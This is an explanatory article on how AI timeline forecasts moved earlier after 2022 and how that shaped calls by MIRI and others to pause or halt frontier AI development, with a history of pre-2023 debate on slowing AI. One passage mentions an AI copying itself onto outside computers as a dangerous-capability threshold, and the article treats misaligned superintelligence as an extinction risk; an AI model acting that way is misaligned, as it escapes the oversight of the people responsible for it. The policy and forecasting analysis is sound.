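# How shorter AI timelines after 2022 changed the case for stopping frontier AI development

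## What are AI timelines, and what does a call to halt development ask for?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) of some stated capability will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how expert forecasts have moved over the past five years from around the middle of the century towards the near term. During the same period, some of the people most worried about advanced AI began asking companies and governments to stop building more powerful systems. The shift to shorter timelines is one plausible reason among several for these calls.

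The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000, began with technical work on how to make AI safe. Its governance researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that MIRI turned to policy and public communication in mid-2023. It now argues for a worldwide halt.

### A timeline is a spread of dates

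People usually quote a timeline as a single year, which is normally the median of the forecaster's probability distribution. For every date *t*, the distribution gives a probability *F(t)* that the AI in question exists by then. The median is the date at which *F(t)* reaches 50%, and readers can infer very little about the rest of the curve from it alone.

Take two invented forecasters who both put the median 15 years away. One is fairly confident of the date and the other is very unsure. (For anyone who wants to check the arithmetic, both curves are lognormal, with a spread of 0.5 for the confident forecaster and 1.5 for the unsure one.)

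| Chance that the AI exists within | Confident forecaster | Unsure forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1% | 23% |
| 10 years | 21% | 39% |
| 15 years | 50% | 50% |
| 30 years | 92% | 68% |

A newspaper would print the same year for both forecasters. But if a government asked whether it had to be ready for the AI within five years, the confident forecaster would say "almost certainly not", while the unsure one would put the chance of arrival by then at nearly one in four. The unsure forecaster also sees a higher chance that the AI still won't exist after 30 years (32% against 8%). Great uncertainty is therefore different from a long timeline, because it makes both very early and very late arrival more likely.

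Some timelines are expressed in words rather than as numerical probabilities. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* says the institute would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. This describes a wide distribution with most of its probability within two decades, so a single year would summarize it poorly.

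Numerical forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets, models that extrapolate the growth of computing power, and standing panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, is based on questions answered in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records.

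### What the forecasts are about

A forecast date is useful only if the forecaster says which event it refers to, and forecasters who use the same terms can mean different events.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans can do. Definitions differ on how much of that work AGI must be able to do. Barnett and Scher mean AI that is about as capable as humans across the vast majority of intellectual tasks, such as a system that could do the job of any human who works remotely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mainly uses the term for AI that can do most economically valuable work, across a wide range of domains, at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers often use the term "high-level machine intelligence", which means machines that outperform humans at every task.

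Asking when AI will be able to do every task, rather than most tasks, can move a forecast a decade or more later. AI progress is uneven, so the last few tasks may take much longer than the rest. If physical tasks are included, the date also depends on progress in robotics. In one large survey of researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review that reports these figures notes that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked when occupations would become *automatable*, so the wording itself probably accounts for a good part of the 69-year gap.

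Central estimates from prediction markets and from models of computing power now fall in the 2030s, well before the survey's estimate of 2047. The gap exists partly because forecasters disagree about AI itself and partly because they define AGI differently.

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Most advocates of a halt fear it, and AGI matters to them largely as the step before it. MIRI expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up its own improvement. Barnett and Scher assume that superhuman AI would arrive less than a decade after roughly human-level AI, and possibly much sooner. Someone who expected the gap to last fifty years could consistently believe that AGI is near and the danger is remote.

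Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is alignment in a loose sense. MIRI's claims concern a harder problem, which it defines as robustly directing *superintelligent* AI at intended objectives. MIRI does not consider good behaviour in present systems to be much evidence of success at that problem.

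Frontier development is the training of AI systems more capable than the most capable existing ones. The frontier moves, so a rule against frontier development would stop different projects this year than it would have three years ago. Such a rule would also leave much of AI unrestricted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would halt dangerous advances in capability and keep current, safe applications available.

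### What people ask for, and what would end it

"Pause AI" can mean anything from six months without a new flagship model to a ban lasting many decades. The requests differ in what has to stop, and even more in the exit condition, which is what must be true before work can start again.

A *fixed pause* ends when the time runs out. The best-known request of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They also wrote that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident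 that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, but they did not make the end of the pause depend on this.

A *conditional pause* sets conditions for both stopping and resuming development. Development continues until a test shows that a system has some dangerous capability, such as copying itself onto outside computers and keeping itself running there. Regulators would set the test and the threshold in advance. A developer whose model reached the threshold would have to stop, and could resume only after producing good evidence that the harm would not follow. If no model reaches the threshold, development never has to stop. Supporters like that safety researchers would have more capable models to study by the time the pause began. The obvious worry is that the test would detect the danger too late.

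Events can also be a trigger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance proposals includes a scenario in which an AI disaster is widely recognised as a warning of worse to come and leads to agreement on a short pause. MIRI does not want to rely on this, since a catastrophe may come without such a warning.

An *indefinite halt* has no set end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, asked for one in March 2023 in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, where he said a six-month moratorium would not fix the problem. He wanted the moratorium on new large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions. An indefinite halt need not be permanent, but the term doesn't specify what would end it.

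Under Barnett and Scher's plan, the halt could end once humanity has justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe. They expect this to take years or decades of concentrated research, and at one point they allow for centuries. They also say the field has no theoretical roadmap for reaching that point and probably does not yet know all the problems it would have to solve.

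The proposed halt would begin with a pause of months to years while governments worked out rules and monitoring for a long moratorium. The United States might start alone if its lead over China were large enough, though other countries would have to join eventually. The halt could also end gradually, with more activities permitted as understanding improved, and a tightly monitored international project like the physics laboratory CERN might go ahead while everyone else remained paused.

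A *prohibition until a stated condition is met* specifies when the ban would end. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement of this type, reproduced in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Both conditions must be met, so public opposition could keep the ban in place even after scientists agreed that development could proceed safely and controllably.

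The statement's proposed ban is narrower than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Its preamble, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Taken literally, the ban would let laboratories train their next model as long as it fell short of that threshold. MIRI thinks nobody can predict where the threshold is, so it wants to stop progress towards superintelligence well before that point.

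Similar-sounding conditions for ending a halt can require different things. MIRI writes in one place that the world should not build superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that it would be survivable, and in another that progress must stop until superintelligence can be made "alignable". Researchers could learn how to make superintelligence alignable years before scientists agreed that it would be survivable. Scher and colleagues set a broader condition in their treaty. It would hold back superintelligence until AI development can proceed without several risks, including extinction from misaligned AI, misuse by malicious actors and geopolitical instability, so solving alignment would not be enough to end the halt.

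### An off switch

The last request is for an *off switch*, MIRI's term for the legal, technical and institutional capacity to stop frontier development if governments decide to. Building that capacity does not stop anything by itself. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development (testimony available on openparliament.ca).

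To be able to halt AI development, governments would identify who is doing advanced work, track the hardware, and restrict the work to a limited number of secure, monitored sites. They would also settle in advance who can order a stop and how the order would reach the people running the machines. Most of this depends on computer chips. Training an advanced system takes many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count, and the supply chain for them is concentrated. Barnett and Scher warn that controlling chips may become less effective, because better algorithms could reduce the number a dangerous project needs and more countries could learn to make their own.

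Any exit condition therefore belongs to the pause or halt that governments later use the off switch for, not to the switch itself. Barnett and Scher make the switch their main request because they see too little political will for a halt today, and because people who doubt that AI threatens extinction may still want the switch for other reasons, such as keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists. MIRI's *Summary* proposes that if a halt is not politically possible now, governments should build the switch first, which could take years, and then halt development when the will exists.

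### The argument in its bare form

Advocates of a halt give many reasons, but one short argument recurs:

1. Aligning superintelligence needs a great deal of work, or work of a kind the field cannot now do.
2. Dangerous AI will arrive soon.
3. So, if development continues, nobody will have solved alignment by the time dangerous AI arrives.
4. So development should stop.

Step 1 is the *difficulty premise* and step 2 is the *timing premise*. The *arrival date* is when developers would build dangerous AI if nobody halted them, and the *solution date* is when researchers would solve alignment. Both dates are uncertain, so each has a probability distribution like those in the table above. Step 3 is the claim that the solution date will very probably fall after the arrival date.

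Step 4 follows from step 3 only with two further assumptions, which advocates usually state elsewhere. The first is that superintelligence without alignment would be catastrophic; MIRI expects it to cause human extinction. The second is that a halt would delay superintelligence while alignment research continued.

MIRI states the two premises together in *The Problem*, its longer statement of the case. It could easily see alignment taking "multiple generations of researchers", and it thinks it extremely unlikely that the world has that much time. Barnett and Scher list the premises separately, as "alignment difficulty" and "timelines", among the assumptions on which their plans depend. They write that the necessary alignment research may take decades of dedicated effort, and that AI capable of catastrophe is likely in the coming years or decades, potentially in the 2020s.

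## How far did forecasts fall, and when did the fall begin?

Most published forecasts of human-level AI moved earlier between 2020 and the end of 2024, some by a dozen years and some by several decades. Most of the drop on the forecasting site Metaculus had happened by October 2022, and the analyst who made the best-known model-based forecast had revised it that August. Both changes came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though people often credit ChatGPT with the shift. Its release does roughly match when forecasts fell in surveys of AI researchers.

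### What AI researchers expected

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace writes in its *FAQ* that she led its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues and asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that nothing badly disrupts scientific work.

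Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each respondent's points, then averages the curves. The headline year is when the average curve reaches 50%.

The first round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, drew 352 replies from 1,634 invitations and gave 2061. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the next two. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 researchers took part and the date barely moved, to 2060. In October 2023, with 2,778 taking part, it was 2047. (Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put the difference down to small changes in their code and data cleaning.)

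Grace's team collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The forecast date moved earlier again, to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio. The forecast time remaining fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

The date for a 10% chance of such machines moved much less than the date for a 50% chance. In 2022, when the 50% date was still 2060, the researchers' averaged forecast already gave a 10% chance by 2029, only seven years away. In 2023 it gave a 10% chance by 2027.

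Forecasts for particular tasks hardly shifted either. Both surveys covered the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. On average the dates came forward by one year, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. This is a little odd, given that the date for AI doing everything came forward by 13 years. Respondents may have changed their minds about tasks not on the list, or their answer about everything may owe more to general impressions than to calculation.

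### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts. The site combines them into a single estimate and scores them once the answer is known. Its two popular questions about AGI use very different tests.

The easier question is about "weakly general AI", meaning a single system that can pass a fairly undemanding Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human), score 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences, beat three-quarters of students on the SAT's math section, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The harder question is about the "first general AI system", which must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those set in job interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car.

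The date for weakly general AI has swung wildly. It stood at about 2050 in early 2020, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* records. By August 2020, after OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3, it was down to 2032, and by October 2021 it was back up at 2047. These two readings come from comments under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, a forum post of April 2022. (The title has simply "AGI", but the numbers match the easier question and not the harder one.)

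Metaculus's forecast date for weak AGI then moved sharply earlier. On 12 April 2022 it was 2036, six years earlier than it had been shortly before. A week later, the blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) gave it as 2033, and an update to the post gave 2029. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that it was 2028 on 31 October. On 24 March 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put it a little over two years away, or about mid-2025.

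Forecasts for the harder question, on general AI, have followed a similar path with later dates. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that in 2020 the forecasts for both questions were in the late 2030s and early 2040s. The general AI forecast then moved later through 2021, and The Decoder puts it at mid-2057 in roughly April 2022. It fell to 2040 by 31 October 2022 and to about 2033 by 24 March 2023. In December 2024 it was 2031.

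### A model, and a tournament

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a median forecast of 2052 for "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with about the processing power of a human brain, then projected falling computing prices and growing budgets to find when somebody could afford it.

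In August 2022 she moved it 12 years earlier, to 2040. By Alexander's count she gave four reasons, and about one and a half of them amounted to OpenAI's GPT models being more impressive than she had expected. Another was a lower bar for what counts as transformative, which changed the event she was forecasting. The rest were corrections to the model's inputs, such as the price of computing, which she had set too high. AI progress therefore accounts for only part of the revision.

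The slower forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. The Institute recruited 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on shorter-range questions) and 89 experts, and rewarded them for accuracy and for good written reasons. One question was about "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar notes that this test is harder than Metaculus's test for "weakly general AI" and easier than its test for "general AI".

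When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the two Metaculus dates were 2028 and 2040. The tournament's superforecasters said 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and its experts said 2046. Definitions alone don't explain the difference between the Metaculus and tournament forecasts, because the tournament's date would then have fallen between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters also gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

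The tournament gives only one reading, so it can't show a fall. The organisers surveyed the participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading, and the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. But that survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an economic transformation just as large. This is a much higher bar than the tournament's, so comparing the two results can't show whether ChatGPT had changed their forecasts.

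The table gives the median date in each series, with the time of the forecast in brackets.

| Forecast | Earlier reading | Last reading before ChatGPT | First reading after GPT-4 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: machines better at every task | 2061 (2016) | 2060 (summer 2022) | 2047 (October 2023) | 2042 |
| AI Impacts: every occupation automatable | 2136 (2016) | 2164 (summer 2022) | 2116 (October 2023) | 2098 |
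| Metaculus: weakly general AI | 2047 (October 2021) | 2028 (October 2022) | mid-2025 (March 2023) | – |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | 2057 (about April 2022) | 2040 (October 2022) | about 2033 (March 2023) | 2031 |
| Cotra: transformative AI | 2052 (2020) | 2040 (August 2022) | – | – |
| Tournament superforecasters: advanced AI | – | 2060 (October 2022) | – | – |

### Dating the fall

Some people date the start of the fall to December 2021. The idea comes from the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, where someone plotted forecasts for the general AI question over time. One reader noticed that the predicted date moved later throughout 2021, then dropped "like a stone" from about December. This puzzled the reader because little seemed to have happened that month. The obvious possible causes, such as Google's language model PaLM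 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, came out the following spring.

Others replied that the data were too noisy to pick out a month. Some forecasts made in early 2022 predicted later dates than those made in late 2021. Another reader thought the plot showed one steep step in early 2022 and little movement afterward.

The other readings support the doubters. The forecast for general AI was still 2057 in about April 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a steep fall that had begun four months earlier. The forecast for weakly general AI moved from 2047 in October 2021 to about 2042 in early April 2022, so its fall could have begun in December. But that was only about five of the 19 years it fell before ChatGPT, and most of the other 14 came within weeks in April.

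Most of the forecasters who commented at the time attributed the April drop to PaLM. Google had built it with much the same techniques as GPT-3 but far more computing power, and the result was clearly better. This suggested that "scaling laws", researchers' existing formulas for how performance improves with more computing power, still held. One forecaster whom Alexander quotes wrote that Google could now turn money into smarter AI almost automatically, without waiting for a theoretical breakthrough. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, may have helped to keep the forecast date early, but it appeared in May, too late to have started the drop.

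On Metaculus, most of the fall came before ChatGPT. The forecast date for weakly general AI fell by 19 years between October 2021 and October 2022, and by only two or three more by the end of March 2023. Alexander concludes that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected it very much. The date for general AI fell by 17 years before ChatGPT, about seven more by 24 March 2023, and about two in the 21 months after that. It is harder to tell when the seven-year fall happened, because the March reading came after the release of both models. Grace and colleagues cite a Metaculus date of 2039 from some point in 2023. If that is the same question, the date barely moved in the first weeks after ChatGPT, and most of the seven-year fall came around the time of GPT-4.

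The researchers shortened their timelines later. In the summer of 2022, when PaLM, Gato and DALL-E 2 were already public, their forecast was still 2060. Its first big drop, of 13 years, came between August 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that period, and nobody surveyed the researchers in between, so the drop can't be dated more precisely. By December 2024, the forecast had fallen another five years.

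The Future of Life Institute's letter and Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite moratorium both date from March 2023, eleven months after the April 2022 drop on Metaculus. People who watched that site already had much shorter timelines well before these calls to stop.

### Did people change their minds, or did the people change?

A median forecast can move without anyone changing their mind if new people join. The Decoder reports that the number of forecasters on the weakly general AI question grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 747 by spring 2023. During the drop of April 2022, one forum reader pointed out that some 60 people had joined the question within days, adding about a fifth to the total. If excitement over PaLM drew the newcomers, they would have pulled the median date earlier even if every existing forecaster had kept the same forecast.

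That probably explains some of it, but it can't explain all of it, because several forecasters said in the comments why they had changed their own numbers, and Cotra, a single forecaster, revised hers in the same year.

The surveys have the same problem in a milder form. Grace's team invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the original two conferences, and the team found that their opinions were very similar to those of the whole group. The fall was also statistically significant (p = .0001) among respondents who answered the question in the same format. A different mix of nationalities could still matter, since respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest.

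Portfolio also relays a reason why the 2024 round's forecast may instead be too late. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the team finds people to invite through venues where those companies publish less and less. If those researchers expect AI sooner than academics do, 2042 is somewhat later than the field as a whole expects.

Survey forecasts can depend heavily on who is asked. In a poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, the typical respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). The gap between that and the 2061 forecast in the 2016 AI Impacts survey more likely reflects who was polled than a rise in forecasts that later reversed. People who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence tend to think it is coming. According to *Expert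 and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the poll's 170 respondents had attended one, and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI.

### What the questions measure

People often complain, fairly, that timeline forecasts use loose definitions. A system could pass all four tests for weakly general AI and still be unable to do most jobs. When Leong posted the March 2023 figures, one reader asked why people were still forecasting weakly general AI, since GPT-4 already seemed to be past it. Another answered that the forecast was about those particular tests, whatever they were called.

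A loose definition is a poor explanation for a fall in forecasts if the definition stays the same. If forecasters gave 2047 for a set of tests in October 2021 and 2028 for the same tests a year later, they had come to expect AI to pass them sooner. The loose definition does limit what can be inferred about dangerous AI. Someone who fears superintelligence can learn something, but not a great deal, from when AI is expected to handle an SAT paper and a video game.

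Differing definitions make it risky to compare forecast series. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) presents a 2019 survey that asked when machines would beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is a much lower bar than beating all people at all tasks, yet the survey's date was about 2060, almost the same as the AI Impacts dates for 2016 and 2022. Either the last tenth of tasks makes no difference to the date, or respondents paid little attention to the definition.

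The AI Impacts surveys allow a sharper test of this, because the team asks a random part of each sample about *occupations* instead of tasks. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for the two should be close. But they were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Grace and her colleagues do not know why the two questions drew different answers. They point out that only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. People answering about occupations also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may well have made full automation seem further off.

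The two series also moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, when the tasks date became one year earlier and the occupations date 28 years later. Both then fell, by 13 and 48 years respectively, and fell again in 2024. Both questions therefore show shorter timelines since 2022, but by different amounts, and "researchers cut 13 years off their timelines" is true only of the tasks question. For readers who share MIRI's worry that AI will speed up its own development, the more telling result may be that "AI researcher" was the only one of the four listed jobs with an earlier date in 2023 than in 2016, while the other three had later dates.

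The format of the question also affects the forecast. The team asked some people for the year in which the chance of machine intelligence would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. In 2023 the first group put machine intelligence 17 years away and the second group 34. Even 34 years is less than the 37 that both groups combined had given in 2022, which gives some support to the view that the fall is real.

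### How good are these forecasters?

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but people can score the same forecasters' predictions about earlier milestones. Alexander did this for the first two AI Impacts surveys. By his grading, the 2016 panel did well, predicting six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 panel did badly. It expected a machine to win at top-level poker in 2027, although one had already beaten champions in 2019. It also predicted that five other milestones were between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey closed.

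If researchers were that far behind in the summer of 2022, some of their 13-year revision was catching up with what AI could already do. In that case the revision looks sensible, but 2060 is a poor baseline because measuring from it overstates how much AI progress sped up in a year.

Platt's law is an old joke in the field that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. In the surveys, the time remaining fell by more than half in eight years, but forecasts for individual milestones still partly fit the joke. Alexander compared the dates given in 2016 and 2022 and found that the typical one had moved three years later over those six years, about halfway between staying fixed and staying the same number of years away.

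One standard measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect foresight and 0.25 for answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Under Leong's post, the forecaster Vasco Grilo reported that Metaculus's community forecasts on AI questions, taken six months before the answer was known, scored 0.240, barely better than answering 50% every time. A version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.119. Both figures are based on only 21 questions, all much shorter-range than AGI.

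The trend in the forecasts is no better a guide than the forecasts themselves. Someone in the same LessWrong discussion fitted a straight line to the forecast dates for general AI and found that they moved 5.5 years earlier with each calendar year. At that rate, the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. With only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the rate was 16 years per year and the two dates would match on 31 October 2023. No system that met the question's terms appeared on either day.

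## Why did few people worried about AI ask for a halt before 2023?

Before 2023, most people who feared advanced AI tried to make it safe rather than stop it. They did alignment research, recruited others to the field, and advised or joined the companies building the most capable systems. Some thought they had decades for this work to succeed. Others expected AGI within ten or twenty years but followed much the same plan, because they thought nobody could slow AI down or that trying would make matters worse.

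### Research first

The early plan was to build a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the future of life from Earth might depend mainly on whichever mind first reached some threshold of intelligence, such as the ability to improve itself (quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a 2026 forum post). If that mind had good goals, it could prevent dangerous ones from appearing later. On this view, anyone who stopped would just let someone else build the first superintelligence.

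The plan became more modest around the time of OpenAI's founding in 2015. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, sums up the aim in *What just happened?* (2026) as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities". Researchers were to choose work that would do more to make AI controllable than to make it powerful. If this succeeded, they would solve alignment sooner and powerful AI would arrive at about the same time, whereas a halt would delay its arrival.

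The field of AI alignment stayed small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counts roughly 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. Many of the 300 worked for the developers they worried about. In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing AI (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He compared this to a world where Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties.

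Ngo thinks the arrangement backfired. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers developed it as a step towards supervising much stronger systems. It also helped turn raw language models into products that people wanted to use, including ChatGPT, though Christiano doesn't think it mattered much to ChatGPT's success. A commenter on an earlier part of *What just happened?* offers the less damning explanation that making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it, so any group that worked on both would have got this result.

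### Had anyone considered slowing down?

On 22 December 2022, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI progress (Grace, 2022). She used "slowing down" broadly, to include cutting general funding for AI, moving researchers to less dangerous projects, and halting some kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety.

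Grace mainly objected to a double standard. People had spent fifteen years hoping to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, and when that proved hard, they called it delusional to think many humans could be brought to cooperate. She tentatively thought slowing down was wise, though she did not claim to have shown it, and she mostly wanted people to think about it before they said no. She also acknowledged that she had seen only part of a large community, where people already tried not to speed AI up and sometimes discussed slowing it at a later stage.

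Alexander remembered the debate differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* (March 2023), he wrote that every few weeks somebody had published an essay asking why nobody was trying to slow AI, and that each time everyone agreed, the essay had no specifics, and nothing happened. He had written his August 2022 post, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, to get past that stage. To his annoyance, people then cited him as an authority against slowing down, and he had to explain that he wasn't against it.

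Grace and Alexander may both be right, but about different years. Grace was describing a long-standing habit, and she noted that "a bunch of other people" had recently come to see it as a mistake. Alexander was describing the months around his post. By both accounts, hardly anyone had worked out how a slowdown would happen or answered the objections to it in detail.

According to Grace's summary, Alexander's post gave three reasons to dislike the idea. Careful developers would lose a race to careless ones, the whole world could not coordinate, and AI researchers, whose goodwill was useful, would feel betrayed by their friends. None of these reasons depends on when AGI arrives.

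### The fear of losing a race

If safety advocates could influence only American companies, or only the most conscientious ones, a slowdown might let someone worse take the lead. Grace tests this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building lowers a player's payoff by 1, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. This is an ordinary arms race, and each player does better by building, whether or not the other does.

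She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. The average payoffs to you are now these:

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does better by matching its rival's choice. If the rival builds, building gives a payoff of −6 rather than −10. Two players who can reassure each other that they will hold back therefore have good reason to do so.

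The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster. With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%, and at that level the game is still an arms race. But she made up the payoffs, as she says, and extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as spending the money to build the AI. If the loss from disaster is 100 units instead of 10, building alone is worth 9 − 110*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of disaster, and the lower threshold drops from 45% to about 8%, so someone could accept the researchers' odds and still see no reason to race.

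She also made a spreadsheet model in which each side splits its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed and is slightly more likely than you to use a victory badly. AI is fairly safe, in that unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in mediocre values permanently. In the model, you should put everything into safety, because the rival benefits from half of your safety work, which outweighs the chance of winning you give up. Most people would guess that you should race.

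That is a good argument against racing but a weaker one for a halt, because the rival would build the AI anyway. The best response would then be more safety research, which people worried about AI already planned to do.

### Politics and friendship

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, gave two further reasons not to ask for regulation. He argued that the request would fail, because politicians and voters like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases, and that it would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites".

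Grace answers the first point with a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. People have also long resisted nuclear power and genetically modified food. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic editing of babies, though she knows of no explicit agreement between countries to avoid them. China imprisoned a scientist who tried editing babies' genes.

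She thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every party is tempted to break. People don't need a treaty to keep them from eating sand, and if building superintelligence really would kill the builder, spreading that information might prevent much of it. Stigma or similar local laws in different countries might prevent more. She also thinks regulators wouldn't need to understand AI very well, because people often slow things down by accident and bad rules can obstruct an industry as well as good ones.

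Most of her examples are of technologies that slowed without stopping. A slowdown would satisfy someone who wanted a few more years for research, but it is less comforting to someone who thinks a single reckless project could end the world. The AI industry also had the backing of large companies, which human cloning never had.

Grace's evidence that the public would listen is also weak. She had explained the risk to taxi drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist without much trouble. She guessed that persuading the ten most relevant AI lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted that she had little evidence for this.

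Some feared that calling for a slowdown would betray AI researchers. She replied that many of those researchers thought their work might be catastrophic and presumably did not want to destroy the world. She argued that safety advocates who feared retaliation should say so, and not describe their own caution as a breach of trust. She added that people outside the field could ask for a slowdown even if those inside it felt they couldn't.

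Fear of giving offence kept some people quiet. While writing his retrospective, Ngo reread one of the few earlier forum posts about how little people criticised AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was afraid that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI. He also found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from the years when Christiano worked there.

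Ngo believes that people in the field underrated their own influence and treated powerful AI as so inevitable that helping to build it made no difference. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* replies that they may have lacked that influence. Yann LeCun, who co-founded Facebook's AI laboratory, never accepted their arguments. Elon Musk took the danger seriously, but he still co-founded OpenAI and later started another AI company. The disagreement is hard to settle now because so few people tried to bring about a halt.

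### The objections that did concern time

Some of the objections Grace discusses are about time, but none is that dangerous AI is too far away to worry about.

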